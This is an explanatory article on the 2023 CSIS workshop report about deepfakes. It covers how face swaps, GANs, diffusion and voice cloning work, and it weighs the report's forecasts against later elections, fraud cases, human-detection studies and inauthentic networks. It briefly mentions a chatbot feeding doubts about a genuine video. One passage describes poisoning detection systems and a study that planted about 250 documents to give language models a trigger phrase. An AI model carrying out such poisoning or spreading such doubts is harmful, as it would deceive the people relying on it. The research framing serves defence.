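# "The Evolution of Disinformation: A Deepfake Future", the 2023 workshop report of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service

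## The workshop, the report and its forecasts about the technology

*The Evolution of Disinformation: A Deepfake Future* (2023) is a collection of eight unsigned papers about deepfakes and how they might affect elections, public trust and security work. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), Canada's domestic intelligence agency, invited eight outside experts to a one-day workshop on the subject in Ottawa on 24 May 2023. It published their papers that October as a 102-page report, in English and French.

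Generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, usually from a written prompt, was then new to most of the public. Two days before the experts met, a fake image of dark smoke rising near the Pentagon spread on social media and stocks briefly fell, as the Canadian Press reported in *AI-generated hoaxes pose a 'persistent threat' to public safety* (CKPGToday, 2023).

That image shows how loosely people use the word "deepfake". Canada's terrorism assessment centre treated it as one, although it impersonated nobody. The report's executive summary defines the term more narrowly, as "impersonating media" made or edited by deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. But its definition is also broader than common usage, because it includes text.

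Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what people believe or do, and it need not involve a deepfake or even a falsehood. In August 2023, for example, a network of new and hijacked accounts began posting comments and videos that questioned the political and ethical standards of Canadian members of parliament. A federal monitoring unit said the operation probably originated with the Chinese government, according to CKPGToday.

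### Who held the workshop, and on what terms

CSIS may investigate espionage, sabotage, foreign interference, terrorism and extremism, and subversion. It must also advise the government through intelligence assessments and reports. CSIS described both roles to Canadian senators in *Senate Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade (AEFA)*. The deepfake papers came from two CSIS programmes, one of which exists largely to bring in people from outside, and are not intelligence assessments of that kind.

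The academic side of that programme, Academic Outreach and Stakeholder Engagement, has run since 2008, according to CSIS. It hosts workshops, commissions research based on open sources and publishes the results to stimulate debate. CSIS says one of its aims is to challenge the agency's own assumptions and cultural biases. It had already published on "the security challenges of modern disinformation" in 2018.

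The other host, Analysis and Exploitation of Information Sources, is a working branch with a practical stake in whether images and recordings are genuine. According to *Student*, a CSIS recruitment notice, the branch's staff research social media and other public sources, manage datasets, and analyse financial, biometric and geographic data. Fake faces or posts can contaminate several of these kinds of data.

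CSIS's published agenda has four modules: "Deepfakes in Context", "Capacities and Future Capabilities", "Implications for Intelligence and National Security" and "Implications for Democracy". Together they took up a little under six hours. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. CSIS therefore named neither the speakers nor the writers. This presumably helped people to talk freely to an intelligence agency, but it means that readers cannot weigh a paper by its writer's expertise or commercial interests.

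### Whose views these are

CSIS opens *The Evolution of Disinformation* with a disclaimer that the report is not "an analytical document" and does not represent any formal position of the organisations involved. The wording is standard for the outreach programme. Nearly the same paragraph appears in CSIS's *Histoire du renseignement canadien*, which came out of a workshop for the agency's fortieth anniversary. So CSIS was not distancing itself from these eight papers in particular, but it was not endorsing them either, and could hardly have endorsed them all, since the experts disagreed about how serious the threat was.

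The Canadian Press story of December 2023 correctly described a report "based on papers presented at the event", but it quoted the starkest passages as what "the report said" and left out the report's disclaimer. *Canada flags deepfakes as a societal threat*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, attributed a passage about the future of AI to "the CSIS" and said the agency recommended swift regulatory action. Both were the opinions of unnamed workshop guests. Readers who learned of the report through such coverage would probably have taken it for an official Canadian warning.

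The contributors wrote about the future in short hypothetical cases and general projections. One warning in the summary is that somebody could poison the data used to train software that detects cyber-attacks, with no likely culprit, date or probability given. None of the papers sets out structured scenarios, in which an analyst varies a few assumptions and works out the consequences of each version.

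Canadian agencies write forecasts that readers can check against events. The terrorism assessment centre's analysis, also from May 2023, predicted that threat actors would "almost certainly" create deepfake images depicting Canadian interests within a year. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) estimated a roughly 10 to 30% chance that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the next general election. The CSIS collection contains little that is comparable, apart from a few remarks about the technology.

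### The eight papers

The Government of Canada website lists the papers in an order that roughly follows the modules of the day:

- *Deepfakes: A Real Threat to a Canadian Future* is an overview of the harm that deepfakes could do in Canada.
- *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and the Human Response* concerns how people perceive and react to false media.
- *Real People Using Fake People* is about what ordinary members of the public do with the tools.
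- *Commercializing AI* covers uses in technology, industry and business.
- *Implications of Deepfake Technologies on National Security* deals with the ways hostile states, terrorists and criminals could exploit deepfakes.
- *Finding Signals in the Synthetic* is about intelligence work when some of the raw material may be fake.
- *Developing Grounded, Human Rights-Centered Responses to Deepfakes, Synthetic Media, and Audiovisual Generative AI* takes human rights as the starting point for any countermeasures.
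- *Democracy's New Challenge* is about how democracies might cope with generative AI.

The summary also describes harmless uses of the same few techniques, such as film-makers de-aging actors, studios matching lip movements to dubbed speech, and doctors and emergency crews training on realistic simulations.

### How the fakes are made

All the methods current in 2023 rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Training a network means running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the values slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times.

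**Face swaps.** The classic method uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that list. To put person B's face on person A's body, the maker collects many pictures of both faces and trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each person. Because both people share the encoder, its numbers come to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the lighting. Each decoder holds what is particular to one person's face. The maker then runs a frame of A through the encoder and B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. Software blends that face into the original frame and repeats the process for the whole video. The method needs many pictures of the target and new training for each pair of people. It tends to fail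 where the maker has few pictures to train on, for instance when the face is in profile or a hand passes in front of it.

**Generative adversarial networks.** Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this design in 2014. It trains two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and gives the probability that it is a real one from the training set. Training alternates between them, and both are scored on the same quantity:

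average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

Each adjustment to the discriminator raises this quantity, so the discriminator gets better at separating real from generated images, while each adjustment to the generator lowers it. In theory the process settles when the discriminator can no longer tell the two kinds apart and gives every image a probability of one half. In practice training is often unstable, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of picture. The design did very well on narrow subjects such as portraits. It also creates a problem for anyone who builds a deepfake detector, because a forger with a copy of the detector can use it as a discriminator.

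**Diffusion models.** These learn to remove noise. During training, software takes a real image and mixes it with random noise:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where only static remains. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. The training error is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise the software added. To make a new picture, the user starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and the process repeats until an image emerges. A written prompt steers the process because training used captioned images. A separate network turns the words into numbers, which feed into every step.

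Video is much harder to generate than a single image because a face or a jacket has to stay the same in every frame, and ten seconds at 24 frames per second is 240 frames. If a model makes each frame separately, the result flickers, so a video model has to remove noise from many frames together, which takes far more computation and memory.

A common design for voice cloning has three stages. An encoder reduces a recording of the target to a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words. A synthesiser combines those numbers with a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A third network, the vocoder, turns the chart into audible sound. Because developers train the system on many speakers beforehand, it needs only a short sample to clone a new voice. Microsoft's VALL-E, a research system of January 2023 with a somewhat different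 design, worked from three seconds of speech. A related technique replaces the written text with another person's speech, so an impostor can speak in someone else's voice.

### The technical forecasts in 2026

According to the report's summary, it was "a certainty" that deepfake technology would keep getting more realistic, more efficient and cheaper, and it did. This was the report's broadest and safest forecast, so the few specific statements about what the systems could do, or soon would, are a more useful test.

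According to the report, diffusion models were not yet fit for production-quality video. That was fair in May 2023, for the reasons just given, but it soon went out of date. In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a diffusion model that produced clips of up to a minute. By November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), standard clips ran to 15 to 30 seconds, and built-in sound, an afterthought a year earlier, was a baseline expectation for a video model.

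The contributors also expected people to generate video on demand from a prompt, and this has happened. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released on 25 November 2026, is a good example. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, an article on the technology site DoNews, reported that it makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one go, including cuts between shots. The prompt can be up to 20,000 characters long and can include as many as 20 reference images, videos and recordings. The price is half a yuan per second, so the longest clip costs 15 yuan, or roughly two US dollars. Sand.ai says this is a tenth of the price of comparable models. As the seller, it also suggests using the model for advertising, short dramas and game trailers, which are all commercial production.

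MAGI-2 can also edit existing footage, changing a person or an action while largely preserving the framing, the camera movement and the rest of the performance. This feature is less prominent but may matter more for deepfakes. With the older face-swap method, a forger had to collect pictures and train a model for each target.

Access to these models varies. Sand.ai requires businesses to apply to connect their own software to MAGI-2 and is serving strategic partners first, while individual creators can use the model through another platform, LibTV. But gen-ai.news found that one of the top three models for quality has open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such a model, and its developer has no practical way to withdraw it or refuse a particular request.

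These rankings are limited evidence about deception because they measure which clips viewers prefer, not whether viewers mistake them for real footage. People compare clips from two models, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. Their votes determine each model's Elo score, a type of rating also used in chess.

The report's boldest forecast was that convincing human-like agents that respond in real time would arrive within two to three years, between May 2025 and May 2026. Real-time voice came sooner, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. Its average response time to speech was about a third of a second, close to the pace of human conversation.

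Live video took longer. Most video models still take a prompt and return a finished clip after a delay. Visko's Orbis instead streams 4K video continuously and takes new prompts while it runs, according to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026). Orbis appeared in September 2026, a few months after the deadline.

Orbis generates a picture that users can steer, but it doesn't listen and answer as a person would. The forecast was about an agent that has to produce the face, voice and conversation together, without a human impostor. Speech can now be generated at conversational speed and video at live speed, so the forecast looks about right on speed, though perhaps slightly early for video. Whether such an agent is convincing depends on who is watching and for how long, and the experts set no test for that.

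## What the report expected for elections, public trust and security agencies

People forged documents, impersonated officials and flooded debates with rumours long before deep learning. With this in mind, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service judged in its executive summary that deepfakes were more likely to advance existing security threats than to create new ones. Some contributors saw a much greater threat than this, and others a much smaller one. They disagreed partly because they grouped very different attacks together, since a video that fails to persuade voters can still fool an accounts clerk.

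### Elections and public trust

The best-known scenario is a fake video released just before a vote. A day or two before polling, an attacker might post a fabricated clip of a candidate confessing to a crime. Journalists need time to trace the footage and consult experts, and the campaign needs time to get its denial to the people who saw the clip, so the fake only has to be believed until the polls close. To affect the result, it also needs a close race and viewers who might still change their minds or stay home.

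The fear that corrections arrive too late rests largely on a study the contributors cited by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018). They followed about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to sort true from false. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots spread both kinds at similar rates, so the difference came from people's choices. But the sample contains only stories that fact-checkers chose to check, and almost all of them predate deepfakes.

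In another scenario, people share a picture of an opposing leader in handcuffs to show which side they are on, even though they can see it is fake. This is likely to increase hostility between the camps rather than create false beliefs. Fact-checks do little about this, because the people sharing the picture already know it isn't real.

An attacker can also produce thousands of mediocre posts instead of one good fake. The posts can work even if nobody believes them, because people looking for a candidate's statement or voting instructions have to get past them first, and some will give up. Text matters more than video here because it costs almost nothing to generate, which supports the report's broad definition of a deepfake.

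### How well people spot deepfakes

To assess how well people detect deepfakes, the contributors relied on an experiment by Nils Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Ivan Soraperra (2021), who showed 210 people a series of short videos and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants judged about 58% of the videos correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They called roughly two thirds of the videos authentic and overestimated their own ability. Neither a warning about the harm deepfakes do nor a cash reward for correct answers improved their accuracy.

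That is at the low end of the 58 to 89% accuracy reported in studies of video, according to the review in *Is this real?*. Still pictures of faces are harder to judge. In most of the nine studies of face images in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), untrained viewers scored near chance.

The newest video models have made fakes even harder to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips of a person speaking. The participants recognised 52.6% of the new AI-made clips as fake, against 74.5% and 69.8% for two collections of mostly older kinds of fake. Their accuracy on real clips was similar in every collection, at about three quarters.

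Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. They were therefore more than twice as likely to reject a fake clip as a real one, whereas a viewer who was purely guessing would reject both at the same rate. Shykula and colleagues overstate the result when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance and use the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The subtitle does fit one of the seven generators, LTX 2.3. When it animated the first frame of a real video, participants called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they did real footage.

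Two other experiments from 2026 gave quite different results. In *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people judged historical, film and nature clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 people judged four videos each. They were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they got more of the deepfakes wrong.

| Experiment | Type of fake | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake |
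|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Fully generated speakers, no sound | 52.6% | 24% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Generated from text | 43% | 36% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Animated from a still image | 79% | 36% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 21% |

Animated stills were the easiest fakes to detect in one experiment and among the hardest in another, so a single figure for human detection means little without details of the generator and subject matter.

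The last column usually gets too little attention. If one clip in a hundred were fake and viewers performed as they did in the study by Shykula and colleagues, then out of 10,000 clips they would catch 53 of the 100 fakes but also reject about 2,400 genuine clips. Roughly 98% of the clips they rejected would be genuine. People scrolling at home are probably less suspicious than people in an experiment about fakes, but they come closer to this result as they learn to doubt what they see.

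### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A politician caught on a real recording can benefit from deepfakes without making one, by claiming that the recording is AI-generated. Because people know deepfakes exist, some believe the claim and others are no longer sure whether the recording is real.

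Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether this works in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each party, none of them still active. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the video instead. In the main comparison, participants then saw either no response or an invented one in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

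Both versions worked against written stories. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed supporting the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Across the experiments, the claims raised support by about 0.2 standard deviations, and even voters from the other party became less opposed. The claims failed against video in three of four comparisons. The exception was blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022 after having no clear effect in 2021.

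Part of this dividend may come simply from denying a story. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that calling a story misinformation worked better than apologizing but had no statistically clear advantage over a plain denial. These claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. The reassuring result about video is the most likely to be out of date, because the last experiment took place before anyone could generate a convincing video from a prompt.

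Events since then suggest that video now resolves few disputes about what is real. In March 2026 a rumour spread that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and that an AI double had replaced him. The supposed proof was a real press conference in which he seemed to have six fingers. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reported that one post about it drew nearly five million views. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up his hands for the camera. According to BOOM, the video backfired, partly because the chatbot Grok had already added to the doubts.

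Fact-checkers had to work hard to show that the café video was real. PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in it to those in a video that the café's designers had posted in September 2025. The deepfake detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, but an analysis by two Northwestern University researchers gave mixed results.

The people who gained were those who wanted Netanyahu dead, or wanted others to think he was. This was not strictly a liar's dividend, because Netanyahu was not escaping blame. In Sudan, army supporters similarly insisted that the rival commander known as Hmedti had died and that all evidence to the contrary was AI-made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) includes a survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports, in which 47.4% of the 378 respondents who had seen a later video of Hmedti distrusted it or were unsure.

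Falsely claiming that evidence is fake can also be useful even if nobody believes the claim. For example, a commander on trial for war crimes might say that AI cloned his voice on a recording of an unlawful order. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that such a challenge can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it. The prosecution still has to respond, which can require experts and delay the trial.

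### Impersonation, false orders and hoaxes

Several of the security scenarios involve deceiving a single person. The attacker clones the voice of a minister or chief executive from public speeches, contacts a subordinate and asks for a payment, a document or a login code. The request relies on rank and urgency, as telephone fraud has long done. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about 25 million US dollars after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

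Soon afterwards, in May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials. In June somebody imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. American officials said the attempts were crude and had failed, but the incident shows that an attacker now needs very little to get a message to a foreign minister.

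Deepfakes can also be used to give false orders to troops. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier to expect such a fake, and Zelensky posted a rebuttal the same day. No unit is known to have surrendered. Armies don't normally take orders from a news website, so a fake like this threatens morale more than the chain of command.

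The tactic has continued despite that failure. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The research organisation NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

Deepfakes can also deceive the software that runs biometric checks. Some banks identify callers by comparing their voices with stored voiceprints. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at a British bank by playing an AI clone of his voice over the phone. He also had to give his date of birth, which a fraudster could find fairly easily. Face checks have a similar weakness if an attacker can feed the software a generated video in place of the camera's picture.

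Canada's Integrated Terrorism Assessment Centre focused on hoaxes by violent extremists. It argued in May 2023 that extremists with limited means might fake an attack because they could not carry out a real one. A convincing image of an explosion could cause panic and draw police away from other work. The centre also thought hoaxers might start competing with each other to cause real-world effects such as economic damage, CKPGToday reported.

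The report's forecast of deepfakes depicting Canadian interests came true in about three months. The federal unit that exposed the August 2023 campaign against members of parliament found that it included probable deepfake videos of a Chinese-speaking critic of Beijing who lives in Canada. But "Canadian interests" covers almost anything, and the scenario that motivated the forecast was an extremist faking a bomb, whereas this campaign was a suspected Chinese government operation. No extremist hoax of that kind became a well-known Canadian case in the same period.

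### Intelligence work

Intelligence agencies, like voters, could be flooded with fakes. CSIS's summary raises the possibility that an adversary could use fake conversations, videos and text to distract analysts from real intelligence or distort their view of human sources. The attacker gains even if analysts eventually identify every fake, because making one takes minutes and ruling it out can take hours.

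Open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as social media posts and commercial satellite images, is especially exposed to deepfakes. The war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran in 2026 tested this. Within days, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-made images and videos, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, also citing BBC Verify, reported that such material had been viewed hundreds of millions of times. Much of the other misinformation was old footage with a new caption, which fits the view that deepfakes add to existing methods.

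One fake was aimed at people who check satellite pictures. Dawn reported that an Iranian news outlet had posted an image of a devastated American base in Qatar. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* traced the "before" picture to a Google Maps view of a different American base, in Bahrain. The "after" picture appeared to be an AI-made copy with damage added, and Google's software found a Google watermark in it. But two missiles reportedly had hit the base in Qatar, so an analyst who caught the forgery and concluded that there had been no strike would have been wrong.

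Impostors also posed as open-source investigators. The Taipei Times (2026) described another fake satellite image, which had gibberish for coordinates. It supposedly showed an Israeli-American strike on an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground. *Der Spiegel* and other German outlets received photographs of Iran that were very likely AI-made through a French picture agency, according to The Decoder. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform. A security agency that trusts a source because reputable newspapers use it could have made the same mistake.

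Data poisoning happens earlier, while engineers are still building the software that analysts rely on. Detection systems learn from large collections of examples, many of them gathered automatically from the internet. An attacker plants false examples there, perhaps malicious traffic labelled as normal, and the finished system overlooks that kind of attack. Researchers have shown that the method is feasible. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of two huge image collections by buying expired web addresses still on the collections' lists. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added about 250 documents to language models' training data and made the models produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. Neither study involved a security agency's detection system.

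### The dispute among the papers

The report's contributors considered similar possibilities but reached very different conclusions. One called the threat from deepfakes "grave and imminent", and another saw a danger to democracy. But one contributor argued that deepfakes rarely change minds, and another that they had so far been "rather harmless". The report also included a warning that overreaction distorts policy.

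The deepfake of President Zelensky gives reasonable support to both alarm and scepticism about deepfakes. Those who are alarmed see proof of intent, because somebody hacked a broadcaster during an invasion to show a president ordering his own army to surrender, and a better fake at a worse moment might have worked. Sceptics point out that the most dramatic political deepfake of its time failed within hours, because Ukrainians were expecting it and knew where to find the real Zelensky. Deepfakes can now be more convincing, but preparation and a trusted channel still help people reject them.

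The sceptics' best argument is that people mostly believe and share political material that suits them, and a crude edit or a false caption is enough for that, so greater realism adds little. The elections of 2024 and 2025 partly support this. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, the feared "deepfake election" did not materialise, although deepfakes and cruder fakes together continued to erode trust. But the argument does not apply to the Arup employee, who had no political motive to believe what he saw.

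The alarmed contributors offered little evidence about terrorism. One wrote that terrorist organisations "surely recognize" the potential of deepfakes for propaganda and for coordinating attacks, as CKPGToday reported. This was an assumption, unsupported by a documented case.

The "rather harmless" paper has a different weakness. It promotes one company's products at length, and because the writer is anonymous, readers cannot rule out that the writer has a stake in the company. This does not make the paper's judgement wrong, and a reasonable person could have defended that judgement in May 2023.

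Overreacting to deepfakes can add to the liar's dividend. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them to spot fakes and made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that by September 2026 experts had the same worry about American voters. An agency that tells the public to distrust everything it sees may therefore add to the distrust that forgers create.

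### Should democracies use deepfakes themselves?

The report also raised the question of whether democratic states should make deepfakes of their own. The argument in favour is that deception is an accepted part of war and can spare lives. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as decoys and misinformation. A fake message that sends an enemy unit to the wrong place, or turns two terrorist leaders against each other, might avoid the deaths an airstrike would cause. The same protocol forbids killing or capturing an enemy by faking a surrender, so even supporters of military deepfakes have to accept some limits.

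The main argument against a democratic government using deepfakes is the risk to its credibility. The government needs its citizens and allies to believe its genuine videos, and a single exposed fake gives every opponent a reason to doubt them. A fake made for a foreign audience may also reach voters at home within the hour, and it makes the government's objections to Russian or Chinese deepfakes harder to take seriously.

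A 2024 paper published by the Republic of Agora lists questions officials should ask before using a deepfake, based on interviews with six experts, including retired generals and a former intelligence chief. The questions include how effective the deepfake is likely to be compared with other methods, and whether only a narrow audience will see it. These criteria favour a message to one commander's phone over a video for a whole population.

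During the Iran war, even official accounts openly shared false content, according to Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. In 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed an Israeli-backed campaign that had used AI-made videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. A few months later, Netanyahu could not convince millions of people that he was alive. The campaign did not necessarily cause that disbelief, but Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab said the episode showed that "the risk cuts both ways", as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

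## How AI-driven influence operations have developed since 2023

Within months of the workshop, the report's best-known scenario, a fake released just before a vote, occurred in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovakia restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the denial harder to spread. Šimečka's party lost by about five points after polls had shown a close race, but polls can be wrong by several points anyway. Researchers don't know how many voters heard the recording or changed their vote because of it, so the claim by some foreign commentators that this was the first election swung by a deepfake is unproven.

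On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, commissioned the call. The man who made the clone said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden won easily, even though his name wasn't on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in. The call may have kept some people at home, but nobody measured this.

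Both fakes were sound recordings, which are cheaper to make than video and give people less to check. Even dramatic cases like these can prove little about a fake's effect. It is hard to count the people a fake reached, and a count would not establish whether it persuaded any of them or whether it changed enough votes to matter.

### Canada's 2025 election

In March 2025, weeks before the federal election, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, published a forecast of threats to the vote. *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) counted 102 reported cases of people using generative AI to interfere with or influence 41 elections in 2023 and 2024. The centre's previous count, for 2021 to 2023, had found one case. Some of the increase presumably came from more people looking for such cases.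 The centre still called serious damage to the coming vote "very unlikely", its term for a 10 to 30% chance.

To measure the deepfakes in circulation, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, which included election day on the 28th. On X they searched for terms such as "carney" and "#cdnpoli", and excluded reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

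To identify the fakes, the researchers trained a neural network on more than five million real and AI-made images. It scored each image between 0 and 1, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a deepfake. In a test on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same platforms, it correctly classified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. A language model then sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose, and another inferred each author's politics from their five most recent posts.

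The detector flagged 5.86% of the images overall (7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky). In the test, it missed more than a fifth of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the genuine images. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of about 6.6%. Because genuine images are far more common than fakes, roughly one in eight of the flagged images was probably real.

The detector flagged 9.24% of images from right-leaning accounts as AI-generated, compared with 3.87% from left-leaning accounts. (The paper's abstract gives 8.66% and 4.42%, but its detailed counts match the first pair.) Much of this gap arises because most of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where both groups shared fewer AI images. On X alone the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%, and on Bluesky left-leaning accounts had the slightly higher rate.

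Politically harmful deepfakes drew only 0.12% of views on X, and all the deepfakes together drew 0.52%. About half of the deepfakes were harmless or unrelated to politics, and many of those were simple logo edits. Realistic images that resembled news photographs were less common but got more views than most other political deepfakes, so a single damaging image could be widely seen even though the average was low.

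The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group that monitored the campaign, similarly concluded in *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025) that nothing had compromised the election's integrity or outcome and that the immediate impact of AI-made content appeared low. The cyber centre had expected this, though a single election can't show whether the estimate of 10 to 30% was right.

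Livernoche and colleagues studied only still images, over six days, on three platforms that did not include TikTok, Facebook or YouTube. The Observatory found that fakes imitating the broadcasters CBC and CTV had spread widely. It rated only two incidents in the campaign above "minor", and one of them was a wave of fraudulent political news linked to cryptocurrency scams. More than one in four Canadians had seen fake political content before the vote, according to The Express Tribune's *Fake political social media content spikes in Canada ahead of elections* (2025). Many of them were therefore targets of financial fraud with no obvious political aim.

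### How the networks of 2026 work

In 2026 researchers at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy and their partners documented three large inauthentic networks, which are groups of coordinated accounts that hide who runs them. All three relied on quantity. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces pages that published invented news. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) exposes accounts that made real influencers appear to say things they had not said.

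| Network | Accounts | Output | Audience response | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 20 YouTube channels | 4,474 videos | Nearly 40 million views | A Dutch-based business |
| Lavigne and colleagues | 340 Facebook pages | 355,296 posts | Over 95 million reactions, comments and shares | Largely in Vietnam |
| Steel | 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts | 3,201 videos | 22.1 million plays | Unknown, almost certainly outside North America |

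Production usually starts with a real headline and a template. On the Facebook pages, a typical story paired a genuine topic with an invented quotation or statistic, and the operators reused stories for politicians from opposing parties. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. The posts sent readers to websites that carried advertising, some of it from Canadian companies and public bodies that did not know where their money was going.

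To present their videos, the YouTube operators used AI avatars and voices, and also paid American voice actors to pose as Albertans. The actors mispronounced words and misunderstood the politics they were describing. Stolen footage is cheaper than an actor and looks more natural than an avatar. The forger takes a clip of a real person talking, generates a new script and a voice to read it, and uses lip-sync software to make the mouth match the new voice. This software typically hides the lower face in each frame and generates a new one to fit the sound at that moment. Unlike the older face-swap method, it doesn't need to be retrained for each victim.

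The last step is to post the results from many accounts under near-identical titles. This is efficient, but it also makes the accounts easier to trace. Ross and colleagues started with the titles of one known channel, Canadian Reporter, and searched YouTube for similar ones. The search returned more than 1,000 channels, of which 35 used almost the same phrasing. The researchers then removed those that might be authentic or were mainly about something else, which left 20.

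In April they could not say who ran the channels or why. Others then linked the channels to a Dutch-based business that makes "faceless" YouTube channels for profit, and YouTube removed them. The campaign seems to have been run to make money, though it looked like covert support for American annexation.

### The "Stolen Faces" network

On 17 June 2026 the American influencer Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok video about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven carried a forged video of her talking about Canadian job losses, American tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The forger had looped the first 21 seconds of her video forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, replaced her voice and redrawn her lips.

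To prove this, the researchers lined up the two videos frame by frame and measured how closely the brightness and colour of matching areas agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Her hair scored 0.90 and her eyes 0.84, but her mouth only 0.61. If she had recorded a second video, her head would not have moved in exactly the same way. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a detector's score because anybody can repeat it, but it requires finding the original video.

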